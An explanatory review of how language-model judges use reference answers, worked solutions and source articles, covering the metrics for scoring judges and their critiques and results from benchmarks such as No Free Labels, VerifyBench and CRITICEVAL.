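# Grounding AI critiques in reference answers and source articles

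## What does it mean to ground a critique in a reference?

Companies and researchers now use language models to assess the output of other language models, because people cannot read all of it. The model doing the assessing is called the judge, and the text it assesses is the candidate. In the simplest setup, the judge's prompt contains a question, a candidate answer and some instructions, so the judge can use only the candidate and what it learned in training, which papers call parametric knowledge. The prompt can also include a reference, which is any material the judge uses as a standard of correctness, such as the right answer to the question or the encyclopedia article the candidate should be based on. A critique is grounded when its objections are based on evidence in the reference or the candidate.

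Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, put the arrangement into symbols. The prompt P holds the question x, the candidate a and the reference r, and the judge J turns the prompt into a verdict V:

V = J(P), where P = {x, a, r}

Because the reference r is just another block of text in the prompt, an experimenter can remove, swap or corrupt it without changing anything else.

The instructions around r also matter because they determine how the judge should use it. Under the strict prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge should pass a candidate only if its final answer means the same as the reference, ignore the reasoning that led there, and use no outside knowledge. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has two looser prompts for choosing between two candidates. Under the first, the judge checks facts against the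 reference and marks down material that goes beyond it. Under the second, the judge decides only which candidate is more similar to the reference. A correct but unusually phrased candidate could easily win under the first prompt and lose under the second.

### Verdicts, critiques and the two ways of grading

A verdict is the judge's decision: correct or incorrect, a score, or a choice between two candidates. A critique is the judge's written account of what is right or wrong in the candidate. Judges often produce both, but a good verdict doesn't guarantee a good critique, since a judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Scoring critiques therefore takes separate methods. Badshah and Sajjad asked three judges (Mistral 7B, Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo) for a true-or-false verdict with a short explanation, and ran each judge five times on the same candidates. The verdicts stayed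 the same from run to run while the explanations changed. Some prompts ask only for a verdict. Shi and colleagues told their judges to reply with only the label of the better output, which is enough to rank models but doesn't help anyone fix the answer.

In single grading the judge scores one candidate answer, while in pairwise comparison it picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note that single grading can miss small differences and that its scores may drift when the judge model changes. They also note that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models under test.

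It also introduces position bias, a tendency to favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 kept its choice in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. Those models date from 2023, but the usual precaution is still to run each pair in both orders and count a changed choice as a tie.

Pairwise grading only compares two responses, so a judge may correctly prefer the better of two wrong answers. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) avoided this by building pairs with exactly one correct response. They also warned that their higher pairwise scores don't prove pairwise grading works better, because the two responses can differ so much in quality that the choice is easy.

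### Three kinds of reference

An invented example shows how references differ. Suppose the question is by what percentage passenger numbers on a small ferry rose between 2023 and 2024, and the candidate answer is: "Numbers rose by 10,000. Dividing by the 2024 total gives 25%. The rise followed a cut in fares." The true totals are 40,000 for 2023 and 50,000 for 2024, so 25% is right. But the division is wrong, because 10,000 divided by the 2024 total is 20%. The last sentence is also false, because there was no cut in fares.

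A reference answer is an answer that the judge should take as correct, in this case "25%". The judge can use it to check the final figure without doing any arithmetic, but can't use it to check anything else. A judge that followed the *BERT-as-a-Judge* instructions would pass this candidate.

A worked solution is a reference answer that shows every step: 50,000 − 40,000 = 10,000, then 10,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.25, or 25%. Because it shows the correct divisor, the judge can point to the exact step where the candidate went wrong. The judge still can't check the remark about fares against the solution, because no step involves fares.

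A source article is the document the judge checks the candidate's claims against. Here it might be a local newspaper story that gives both passenger totals, mentions a second boat and reports that fares stayed the same. With the story in the prompt, the judge can reject the claim of a fare cut and quote the sentence that contradicts it. It can also check the passenger totals of 40,000 and 50,000, which the worked solution assumes. But the story doesn't give the percentage, so the judge has to calculate it and may get it wrong.

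Some errors can only be detected by checking a reply against its source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its main judge, gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system under test retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge that saw only this reply, which reads like sensible caution, found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage put the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot.

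Papers do not use these names consistently. The "reference answers" of Krumdick and colleagues contain the full chain of reasoning for each question, so they are worked solutions. The difference matters when comparing results, because a judge given all the steps has more information than a judge given only the final number.

### From word overlap to model judges

People scored text against references before they used models as judges. BLEU, a 2002 measure for machine translation, and *ROUGE* (2004), a set of measures for summaries, count the words and phrases a text shares with references written by people. They can't be used without a reference. They also don't measure meaning, so "up by a quarter" scores poorly against "a 25% increase" because the two phrases share almost no words.

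*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic scores for news summaries with human ratings, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with a human-written reference, averaged 0.19. GPT-4 as a judge averaged 0.51 without a reference, which is costly to collect for every new task. In the same year, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied pairwise votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Results like these made it attractive to drop references.

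The label "reference-free" is imprecise, however. The judge in *G-EVAL* had no reference summary to compare with, but its prompt did include the source news article.

Researchers soon brought references back, this time in the judge's prompt. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) tested prompts with and without a human-written reference. Zheng and colleagues added references for mathematics, where GPT-4 kept passing wrong answers. They first had GPT-4 answer the question separately, then pasted that answer into the judging prompt. Nobody has checked that such a self-generated reference is right, but wrong passes still fell from 14 in 20 trials to 3, on a test of only ten questions.

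### How researchers score a judge

The obvious way to test a judge is to count how often its verdicts match those of human annotators. Raw agreement flatters the judge, though, because two raters who mark at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose a judge and a human each mark half of 100 candidates correct and half incorrect, and agree on 80 of them, so p_o is 0.8. By chance, both would say "correct" a quarter of the time and "incorrect" another quarter, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

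The correction can be large. If the judge and the human each call 90% of candidates correct, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same 80% agreement then gives a kappa of about −0.11, and they never reject the same candidate.

Published results show the effect in milder form. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges for AI agents that use software tools, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 89.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.606. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, GPT-5.4 agreed with the main judge 81.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. Raw agreement was eight points higher in *AgentJudgeBench*, but kappa was almost the same because more agreement was expected by chance. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 73% for *AgentJudgeBench* and about 53% for *EUDAIMONIA*.

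Agreement between people is a more useful benchmark for kappa than the convention, followed in many papers, of calling anything above 0.6 "substantial". That convention rests on little more than its inventors' opinion. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.801 between people who graded answers by comparing them with a known correct one. An AI judge whose kappa with human graders is near 0.8 on a similar task agrees with them about as well as another person would.

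Work on source articles more often uses balanced accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims and source documents, computes it as the average of the share of good items that the judge passes and the share of bad items that it catches. Random guessing scores about 50%. The averaging keeps a lopsided test set from inflating a judge's score. If 90% of the claims are true, a judge that passes everything scores 90% on plain accuracy but only 50% on balanced accuracy.

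A judge can pass something that is wrong (a false acceptance) or fault something that is right (a false alarm). *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested two commercial models on the 29,320 test claims of LLM-AggreFact. Each model passed about 33% of the unsupported claims and raised false alarms on about 11% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 78%, a single score that hides the difference between the two error rates. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which combines three models, scored 80.0%, and the strictest of the three alone scored 79.6%, even though the combined system raised fewer false alarms and let more unsupported claims through.

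Whether a false alarm or a false acceptance does more harm depends on the use. Hobbs and Hinson point out that in expert review, a false alarm wastes the expert's time and leads people to ignore the checker. When nobody reads the output after the judge, false acceptance is the greater danger.

Papers use the term "false positive" for two opposite errors. Krumdick and colleagues mean an incorrect response that the judge labels correct, which is a false acceptance. *Verify with Caution* (2025) likewise treats "supported by the source" as the positive result. Kumar and colleagues mean a complaint about text that has no error, which is a false alarm. A low false-positive rate can therefore mean that a judge rarely misses errors or that it rarely reports errors that aren't there.

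### Finding the answer and comparing with it

Without a reference, a judge has to find the right answer before comparing the candidate with it. When the prompt already contains the right answer, the judge can concentrate on the comparison. Krumdick and colleagues think this is probably why a correct reference improved the verdicts of every judge they tested.

There is good reason to treat answering questions and judging answers as separate abilities. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that, for most models, skill at one correlated only weakly with skill at the other. Krumdick and colleagues, however, found that judges generally did much worse on questions they had themselves answered wrongly. Both findings make sense if a judge usually needs to be able to solve a question to grade it, but that ability isn't enough. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary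 mathematics problem when asked separately, yet graded answers to it wrongly because those answers misled it. Even when told to solve the problem first, within the same prompt, the judge often repeated the candidate's mistake.

A judge with a reference doesn't have to find the answer, but it still has to compare the response with the reference, which takes some skill. If it knows the answer to the ferry question is 25%, it still has to decide whether "up by a quarter" or "somewhere between 20% and 30%" counts as correct. Krumdick and colleagues gave several methods the same human-written references and had each pick the correct response from a pair. BLEU scored a kappa of 0.02 and ROUGE 0.26. Among the model judges, Yi 1.5 34B scored 0.50 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87.

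## How can the quality of a critique be measured?

A judge can reach the right verdict for a false reason. Suppose a candidate answers 20% to the ferry question because it divided the rise of 10,000 by the 2024 total instead of the 2023 total. The judge marks the answer incorrect but claims the error is that the rise was 12,000. Anyone who followed this critique would change a correct number and leave the wrong division in place.

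Critiques like this are common. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked graduate students to check Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but in 26.0% of all cases a right verdict came with a critique that missed the real error or objected to a sound step. Nearly a third of the right verdicts therefore came with a bad critique. The students also rated 14.6% of the critiques as good despite a wrong verdict, but that figure means little because, under the rating rules, a critique with a wrong verdict failed only if its analysis contradicted the verdict.

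Pairwise comparison has the same problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones and found flawed critiques behind 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. When models solved mathematics problems themselves, right answers rarely came with invalid working. They explain that a mathematics problem has many possible answers, so a bad method seldom produces the right one, while a guess between two candidates is right half the time. Judging a solution correct or incorrect is also a choice between two options, which would explain why Tang and colleagues saw so many bad critiques even in mathematics.

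Checking that a critique fits its verdict doesn't solve this, because critiques often argue coherently for a wrong verdict. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judges, annotators tried to infer the verdict from the critiques behind wrong verdicts. They recovered the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the critiques and the correct one from 2%.

### Splitting a critique into statements

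Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, proposed a method called MetaCritique, which splits a critique into its smallest self-contained statements. It also needs a reference critique, meaning an ideal critique of the same candidate, which the scorer has and the judge never sees. The score combines two shares:

precision = true statements in the critique / all statements in the critique

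recall = reference points that the critique covers / all points in the reference critique

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The earlier ferry candidate gave the right figure of 25% after a wrong division and then invented a fare cut. A reference critique might make four points: the final figure is right, the divisor should be the 2023 total, the division as described gives 20%, and there was no fare cut. A judge might write that the final figure is right, that the divisor should be the 2023 total, and that the rise was 12,000. Only the first two of these three statements are true, so precision is 0.67. They cover two of the four reference points, so recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.57.

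MetaCritique used GPT-4 for every step, including writing the reference answers used to check precision and the reference critiques used to measure recall. GPT-4 labelled 88% to 89% of statements correctly in the precision check, about as many as a person did. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points when it had to write the reference answer and check the statement in a single step.

On critiques written by models, MetaCritique's F1 score had a correlation of 0.89 with scores based on human labels, compared with 0.39 when GPT-4 rated each critique from 1 to 7. This comparison favours MetaCritique because the human labellers worked from the same GPT-4-generated statements and reference critiques that it used. The high correlation therefore mostly shows that GPT-4 applies the procedure as people would.

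Recall also depends heavily on who wrote the reference critique. GPT-4's reference critiques averaged 7.0 statements, while the human-written critiques under test averaged 3.3. In the published ranking, human critiques had higher precision than GPT-3.5's (83.2% against 80.8%) but a lower F1 (64.0% against 68.7%) because they covered fewer of GPT-4's points. A person who names only the one fatal error will score badly on recall. Sun and colleagues concede that recall suits creative tasks poorly, since good critics can make quite different suggestions.

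Precision can depend on the reference critique too. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains judges on human critiques, uses this version of F1:

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

Here M is the total credit for matches, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of points on a checklist drawn from human feedback. A claim now earns credit only if it matches a human point. Suppose the ferry judge adds that the candidate never states the 2023 total, which is true but missing from the reference critique. MetaCritique's F1 rises from 0.57 to 0.60, while the *EnGRICH* score falls from 0.57 to 0.50.

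Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, kept only recall and added two protections against padding. Each judge lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and each reason can match only one human reason, so a vague complaint can't get credit for matching several. In one example, o3 and o3-mini both preferred the right set of short adverts. The o3 critique matched three of the four human reasons, including a broken length limit and a missing product name, while the o3-mini critique praised emoji and formatting and matched none.

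The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. The format may explain part of this shortfall, because the checklists held three to seven reasons and a list of five can match at most five of seven. A judge also gets no credit for a valid reason that the annotators didn't write down.

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai et al., 2026) argues against using reference critiques at all, since a critique can be valid without resembling the reference, or resemble it while making unsupported claims. Its method, DeCert, scores whether a critique's claims are sound, whether they cover the important issues and whether they are enough to support the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. But to score coverage, a language model first has to list the important issues from the question and the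 two candidates. This list serves much the same purpose as a reference critique and can have the same gaps.

### Comparing whole critiques

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scored each critique whole instead of splitting it. GPT-4 compared the critique with a reference critique and scored it from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8. GPT-4-turbo drafted the references and human experts revised them. GPT-4-turbo's scores for critiques had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.66 with the reference and 0.47 without it. The average for people was 0.79. GPT-3.5-turbo barely improved with the reference, from 0.16 to 0.17, which suggests that a reference critique helps little when the model is too weak to make the comparison.

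A small test in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* supports the same conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each of 49 critiques was sound or flawed. Its accuracy was 73.5% unaided and 91.8% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique.

A score from 1 to 10 doesn't show what a critique missed, and it can reflect the scorer's preferences. In the main *CRITICEVAL* results, GPT-4-turbo's critiques scored 7.84, far ahead of the next model's 6.03. GPT-4-turbo may well have been the best critic of its day, but the size of its lead is hard to trust because it had drafted the references and GPT-4 did the scoring. *CRITICEVAL* found no sign that GPT-4 favoured longer critiques when it had the reference. However, *MM-CRITIC* (2025), which uses the same fixed score of 8 for critiques by models that handle images as well as text, reports that GPT-4.1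 tended to score longer critiques higher.

### Checking whether the critique leads to a correction

*RealCritic* scores a critique by the correction it leads to, so it needs no reference critiques. The critic assesses a solution and then writes a corrected one, and the score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. About half the original solutions are already right, so a critic that changes nothing scores about 50%. Across eight sets of questions, o1-mini averaged 65.6% and GPT-4o 55.1%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored only 30.5%, which means it spoiled more right solutions than it repaired wrong ones. A critic therefore loses marks for false alarms that spoil right solutions, as well as for missed errors.

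When a critique is scored by the correction that follows it and the same model writes both, a strong solver can score well by ignoring its critique and solving the problem again. Tang and colleagues checked 100 outputs for this kind of shortcut and found that 98 followed the required process.

Even with a separate reviser, the correction rate depends on the reviser's skill as well as the critique's quality. In tests by Lan and colleagues, InternLM2-20B corrected 50.5% of mathematics and coding answers and Llama-2-70B corrected 42.3%. Both received the same human-revised feedback, so the gap can only come from the revisers. Averaged over the models tested, the correction rate was 43.7% with human-revised feedback, 13.0% with the model's own feedback and 14.4% with no feedback, so models make some corrections without a critique.

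Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, reduced the noise while training critics. Every critique of an answer goes to the same reviser, which writes five revisions from each. A critique's score is the share of its revisions that a judge prefers to the original answer, with ties counting half. This makes critics easier to compare, but the scores apply only to that reviser. They also need a baseline, because revisions made without an outside critic scored 72.6% in the final tests.

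### Deciding whether two objections match

Any score based on known errors needs a rule to decide whether an objection matches one of them. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models that review computer code, calls this matching the central challenge in evaluating such reviews. Suppose annotators marked the ferry candidate's error as "divides by the 2024 total instead of the 2023 total", and a judge writes that the percentage calculation looks wrong. A generous rule would count this as a match, but a strict one would not.

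Comparing a critique's wording with the reference can miss valid comments because reviewers can describe the same defect in different ways, as *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) notes. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* first compares the file, the line numbers (allowing five lines either way) and the type of problem. Claude Opus 4.6 then decides the unclear cases and can award half a point for a partial match. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flawed inputs, gives two points for the root cause, one for a relevant but imprecise diagnosis and none for an unrelated one.

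The rule for scoring near misses can change which critic looks better. Suppose two critics each make 100 objections. Critic A has 30 precise matches and 25 near misses, while critic B has 40 and 5. If only precise matches count, B wins by 40% to 30%. If near misses count fully, A wins by 55% to 45%. If near misses earn half a point, the critics tie at 42.5%.

The choice between strict and generous scoring can change a paper's main result. Kumar and colleagues found a benefit from showing a judge the source under their generous rule but not under their strict one. *iCodeReviewer* (2025), a system for finding security flaws in code, reports both scores, which at least lets readers see the difference.

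An objection that matches none of the human reviewers' objections may still be correct. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), another code-review benchmark, therefore sorts objections into three groups. A confirmed objection raises the same underlying issue as a human reviewer and would lead to the same kind of change. A plausible one is correct and based on the visible code, but no human raised it. A fabricated one describes a bug that doesn't exist or refers to code the model wasn't given. These groups distinguish a judge that finds more problems than the human reviewers did from one that makes them up.

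### Scoring findings by the reason given

Another way to avoid the matching problem is to make the judge choose its reason from a fixed list. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) did this for one type of error, citing a document that a newer one has replaced. It used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, whose publisher records every replacement. Each question asked which document specified a given topic on a given date. The judge saw an answer and the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. It was counted as catching an error only if it named the cited document and gave "replaced" as the reason.

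The strict rule matters because a critic can easily flag an answer for the wrong reason. In a pilot where Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for 11. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of 48 answers that correctly cited the newer document, but none of these objections was about a document having been replaced. Counting every objection would have made Claude look prone to false alarms about outdated documents.

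Even a correct reason is weak evidence of a good critique if the judge gives it whether or not it applies. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 replaced documents, but it also wrongly objected to 43 of 48 answers that cited the same documents on dates when they were still current.

Shah and colleagues then gave the judges a line from a record of which documents had been replaced, to use as a reference. With a correct record, the four judges in the main test caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, no better than a simple lookup in the record. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 corresponding errors each judge caught with no record and with the damaged record presented in four different ways.

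| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though both documents were still in the prompt. The same happened when the researchers deleted a second random half of the replacements. Catches also stayed low with the line "no replacement recorded", which was true. Most of the misses contained no objection at all, so mislabelling doesn't explain them. The samples are small, and the exact losses depended on which replacements the researchers deleted.

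Adding a warning that the record was unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly classified 8 of 48 merely updated documents as replaced when it had no record, none with the "in force" line, and 8 again with the warning. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two against each other.

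The judges left some errors unreported because the list of reasons had no option for a conflict between the record and the evidence. When Shah and colleagues added one, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 errors, while the other judges used it three times or fewer. None of those 14 counts as a catch under the strict rule, though a person reading them would know to check the record.

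## How much does a correct reference answer improve a judge's verdicts?

Researchers began giving judges reference answers because the judges were poor at marking mathematics. Zheng and colleagues called the method reference-guided grading in their 2023 MT-Bench study, and made it the default for that benchmark's mathematics and reasoning questions. GPT-4 passed far fewer wrong answers when it had a reference. But the test was small, and GPT-4 was the only judge and wrote the references itself, so the test couldn't show how much a correct reference helps or whether it matters who writes it.

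### Questions the judge can't answer itself

Krumdick and colleagues designed a larger test to investigate those two unknowns. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The company pays $3,000 in April 2023 and $9,000 in March of each of the next two years. The accounting rule is to spread the $21,000 total evenly over the lease, so the nine months of 2023 cost $7,875. A judge that hasn't learned the rule could easily accept an answer of $3,000, the cash the company paid that year.

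The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting the errors they found in its answer key. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 candidate answers. Three people marked each candidate, and one wrong step was enough to fail it. The researchers left out the 14% of candidates on which the markers reached no consensus or settled on "not sure".

Five of the six models then served as judges: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi 4, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 34B. Each judged the candidates with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written solution. Because the judges had also sat the test as candidates, the researchers knew which questions each of them could answer. The April 2026 revision of the paper gives these kappas with the human markers for pairwise grading:

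| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Human-written | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

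Most of the benefit of a correct reference comes on questions the judge can't answer correctly itself. GPT-4o gained 0.14 on questions it could answer and 0.53 on those it couldn't. Such questions weren't rare, since GPT-4o missed 32% of the finance questions and every other judge missed nearly half or more.

The judge's own answer, by contrast, helped all five judges only on questions they could answer. Averaging over all questions obscures this. When GPT-4o used its own answers, its F1, an alternative score in the same paper, rose from 0.82 to 0.86 overall but fell from 0.62 to 0.54 on the questions it had answered wrongly.

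The prompt's strong wording may have made this worse. Whenever the judge had a reference, the prompt included the claim that the reference "is always correct", even when it was the judge's own unchecked answer.

In single grading, GPT-4o's overall kappa was 0.47 with no reference, 0.52 with its own answer as the reference and 0.68 with the human-written reference. Phi 4 improved most, from 0.27 with no reference to 0.72 with the human-written one. A second prompt, which the researchers wrote from scratch, gave much the same results.

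In single grading with human-written references, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.59 on questions it could answer and 0.81 on those it couldn't. The gap probably comes from how kappa is calculated rather than from better judging, since the F1 scores for the two groups were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.84. Most candidate answers to the questions it could answer were probably right, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa.

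A more serious worry is that the human markers had the same human-written references as the judges and were told to grade as if those references were correct. Some of the gain could therefore come from judges and markers relying on the same references, including any mistakes in them.

Another experiment in the paper partly addresses this. The researchers took the questions that the markers said GPT-4o had answered correctly, and gave its answers to all five judges as references. Kappa on these questions was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with the human-written ones. So about two-thirds of the gain remained when the judges used references that the markers hadn't worked from. Where a judge had itself failed the question, kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.52 with GPT-4o's answers, close to the 0.57 reached with human-written references. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that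 a reference's correctness matters more than its author, and that having people check model-written references is good enough.

### A weak judge with a reference against a strong judge without one

If references help this much, a cheap judge with good references might replace an expensive one. The first version of *No Free Labels*, from March 2025, claimed that a weaker judge with good references could beat a stronger judge with model-written ones. The revision compares the small judge with a larger one "without human references".

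The revised figures support the claim for single grading. Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 with human-written references, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own answers and 0.47 for GPT-4o without a reference. In pairwise grading, the two judges performed about equally well. Qwen's F1 was 0.85 with human-written references, while GPT-4o's was 0.86 with its own answers and 0.82 without a reference, with margins of error of 0.01 to 0.03.

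Questions with short, checkable answers give clearer evidence. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 mathematics, logic and general reasoning questions from 41 sources. Each question has a reference answer, plus one right and one wrong candidate answer. The judge sees one candidate at a time, so guessing scores 50%. They ran 12 judges with and without the reference answers, and 11 did better with them, by 5.6 to 19 points.

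Qwen3-1.7B scored 81.1% with reference answers, slightly above the 80.2% that Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model over a hundred times larger, scored without them. Size still helped when both models had references, as the larger one then scored 93.8%. References raised Qwen3-32B's score from 78.9% to 95.8%, removing four-fifths of its errors.

A judge must be able to compare two answers to benefit from a correct reference. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose only from 55.4% to 61.0% with a reference. Llama 3.2 1B scored about 44% with or without one, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often failed to give a usable verdict.

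As in the finance test, the people who labelled the candidates had the reference answers. If a reference was wrong, a judge that worked out the correct answer itself would be marked wrong. The scores for judges without references are therefore probably slightly too low.

### Mistakes that remain with the right answer in the prompt

Even the better judges in *VerifyBench* made mistakes when given a correct reference answer. Yan and colleagues traced many of these mistakes to poor comparison. Judges rejected candidates that listed several correct values in a different order from the reference. They also rejected algebra that was equivalent to the reference but not simplified, which is like failing x(x + 1) because the key says x² + x. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of numerical answers correctly but only 78.1% of equations. Knowing more about the subject wouldn't necessarily stop a judge from rejecting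 a correct equation, because the judge already has the answer.

The researchers also built a harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, from cases where five strong judges split three to two. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% on the ordinary set to 72.6% on this one, and the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, fell from 95.9% to 87.9%. GPT-4o barely beat the 70.9% that a judge would score by rejecting everything, since 709 of the 1,000 candidate answers in the hard set are wrong.

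The hard set is biased against the five judges used to select it, because it includes only items that two or three of them got wrong. Llama 3.3 70B's score of 54.7% is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on hard cases picked another way. The results for GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b don't have this problem.

### Telling the judge how to use the reference

In the cases so far, the right answer has been a matter of fact. Many judges have a looser task, such as choosing the more helpful of two replies, where a reference is only one example of a good reply. Shi and colleagues studied this case with 11 open-weight judges, from Mistral 7B to Qwen 2.5 72B, on 1,385 pairs of replies from five datasets. They measured how often the judges preferred the same reply as people did. GPT-4o wrote the references, which the researchers call "sometimes flawed".

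With a plain prompt and no reference, the judges averaged 72.3%. Adding the reference with little guidance raised this to 74.0%. The average was 79.1% with RefEval, a prompt to check facts against the reference and mark down extra material, and 77.7% with RefMatch, a prompt to judge only which reply is more similar to the reference.

RefEval adds both a reference and better directions to the plain prompt. To separate their effects, the researchers also ran a prompt with similar directions and no reference, which averaged 73.7%. By that comparison, the reference itself added 5.4 points. The paper's judge-by-judge scores average 75.8% for the directions alone and 80.0% for RefEval, a smaller gain of 4.2 points. By either figure, the reference helped more when the judge had directions for using it.

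For some small judges, most of the improvement came from the directions. Mistral 7B scored 47.0% with the plain prompt, 61.2% with directions alone and 69.6% with RefEval. Llama 3 8B went from 60.1% to 72.3% and then 77.5%. Llama 3.1 70B gained almost nothing from either, scoring 85.2%, 85.6% and 85.9%. The paper states that RefEval significantly beat the reference-free prompts for every judge, but its table lists Qwen 2.5 14B at 83.3% with directions alone and 82.4% with RefEval.

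The directions could introduce biases. RefEval has the judge consider "how closely an output matches this successful Reference Output" and treat "extraneous content" beyond the reference as something that "should be discouraged". If the reference for the ferry question is just "25%", a reply of "25%" should beat "25%, from 40,000 passengers to 50,000", although many readers would find the longer reply more useful. A reply could also lose for including something important that the reference leaves out. Since GPT-4o wrote the references, models that write like GPT-4o may get an advantage.

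A test with GPT-4o as the judge suggests that rewarding similarity to a reference can make a strong judge less accurate. GPT-4o scored 86.9% with the plain prompt and no reference. With its own answers as references, it scored 87.6% under RefEval but only 84.6% under RefMatch, whereas the 11 weaker judges had gained 5.4 points from RefMatch. Comparing a reply with a reference is probably easier than judging its quality, so RefMatch would help weak judges but hold back a judge that can already assess quality well.

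References also raised the agreement rate between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. This helps when an evaluation has to give the same result with different judges, but it isn't separate evidence of accuracy, because judges given the same reference can pick up the same peculiarities from it.

A judge can depend less on a single reference by judging each pair several times, with a reference from a different model each time, and taking a majority vote. With five references, this raised the average from 81.4% to 82.3%, a small gain for a method that requires five times as many judgments.

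The quality of the reference had a less consistent effect. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, GPT-4o's references added 2.4 points over the prompt with directions alone, while references from Tulu 2 7B, a much weaker model, added 0.2. With Qwen 2.5 7B as judge, the gains were 2.5 and 2.1 points. A small judge may benefit from almost any competent reference, while a large one needs a reference better than it could write itself.

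Shi and colleagues looked for the same effect in stronger judges by improving the references. On a set of 319 difficult pairs, GPT-4o scored 85.4% with directions alone, 86.8% under RefEval with its own references, and 88.4% after an expert had edited some of them. GPT-4.1 scored 85.3%, 86.7% and 88.6% under the same three conditions.

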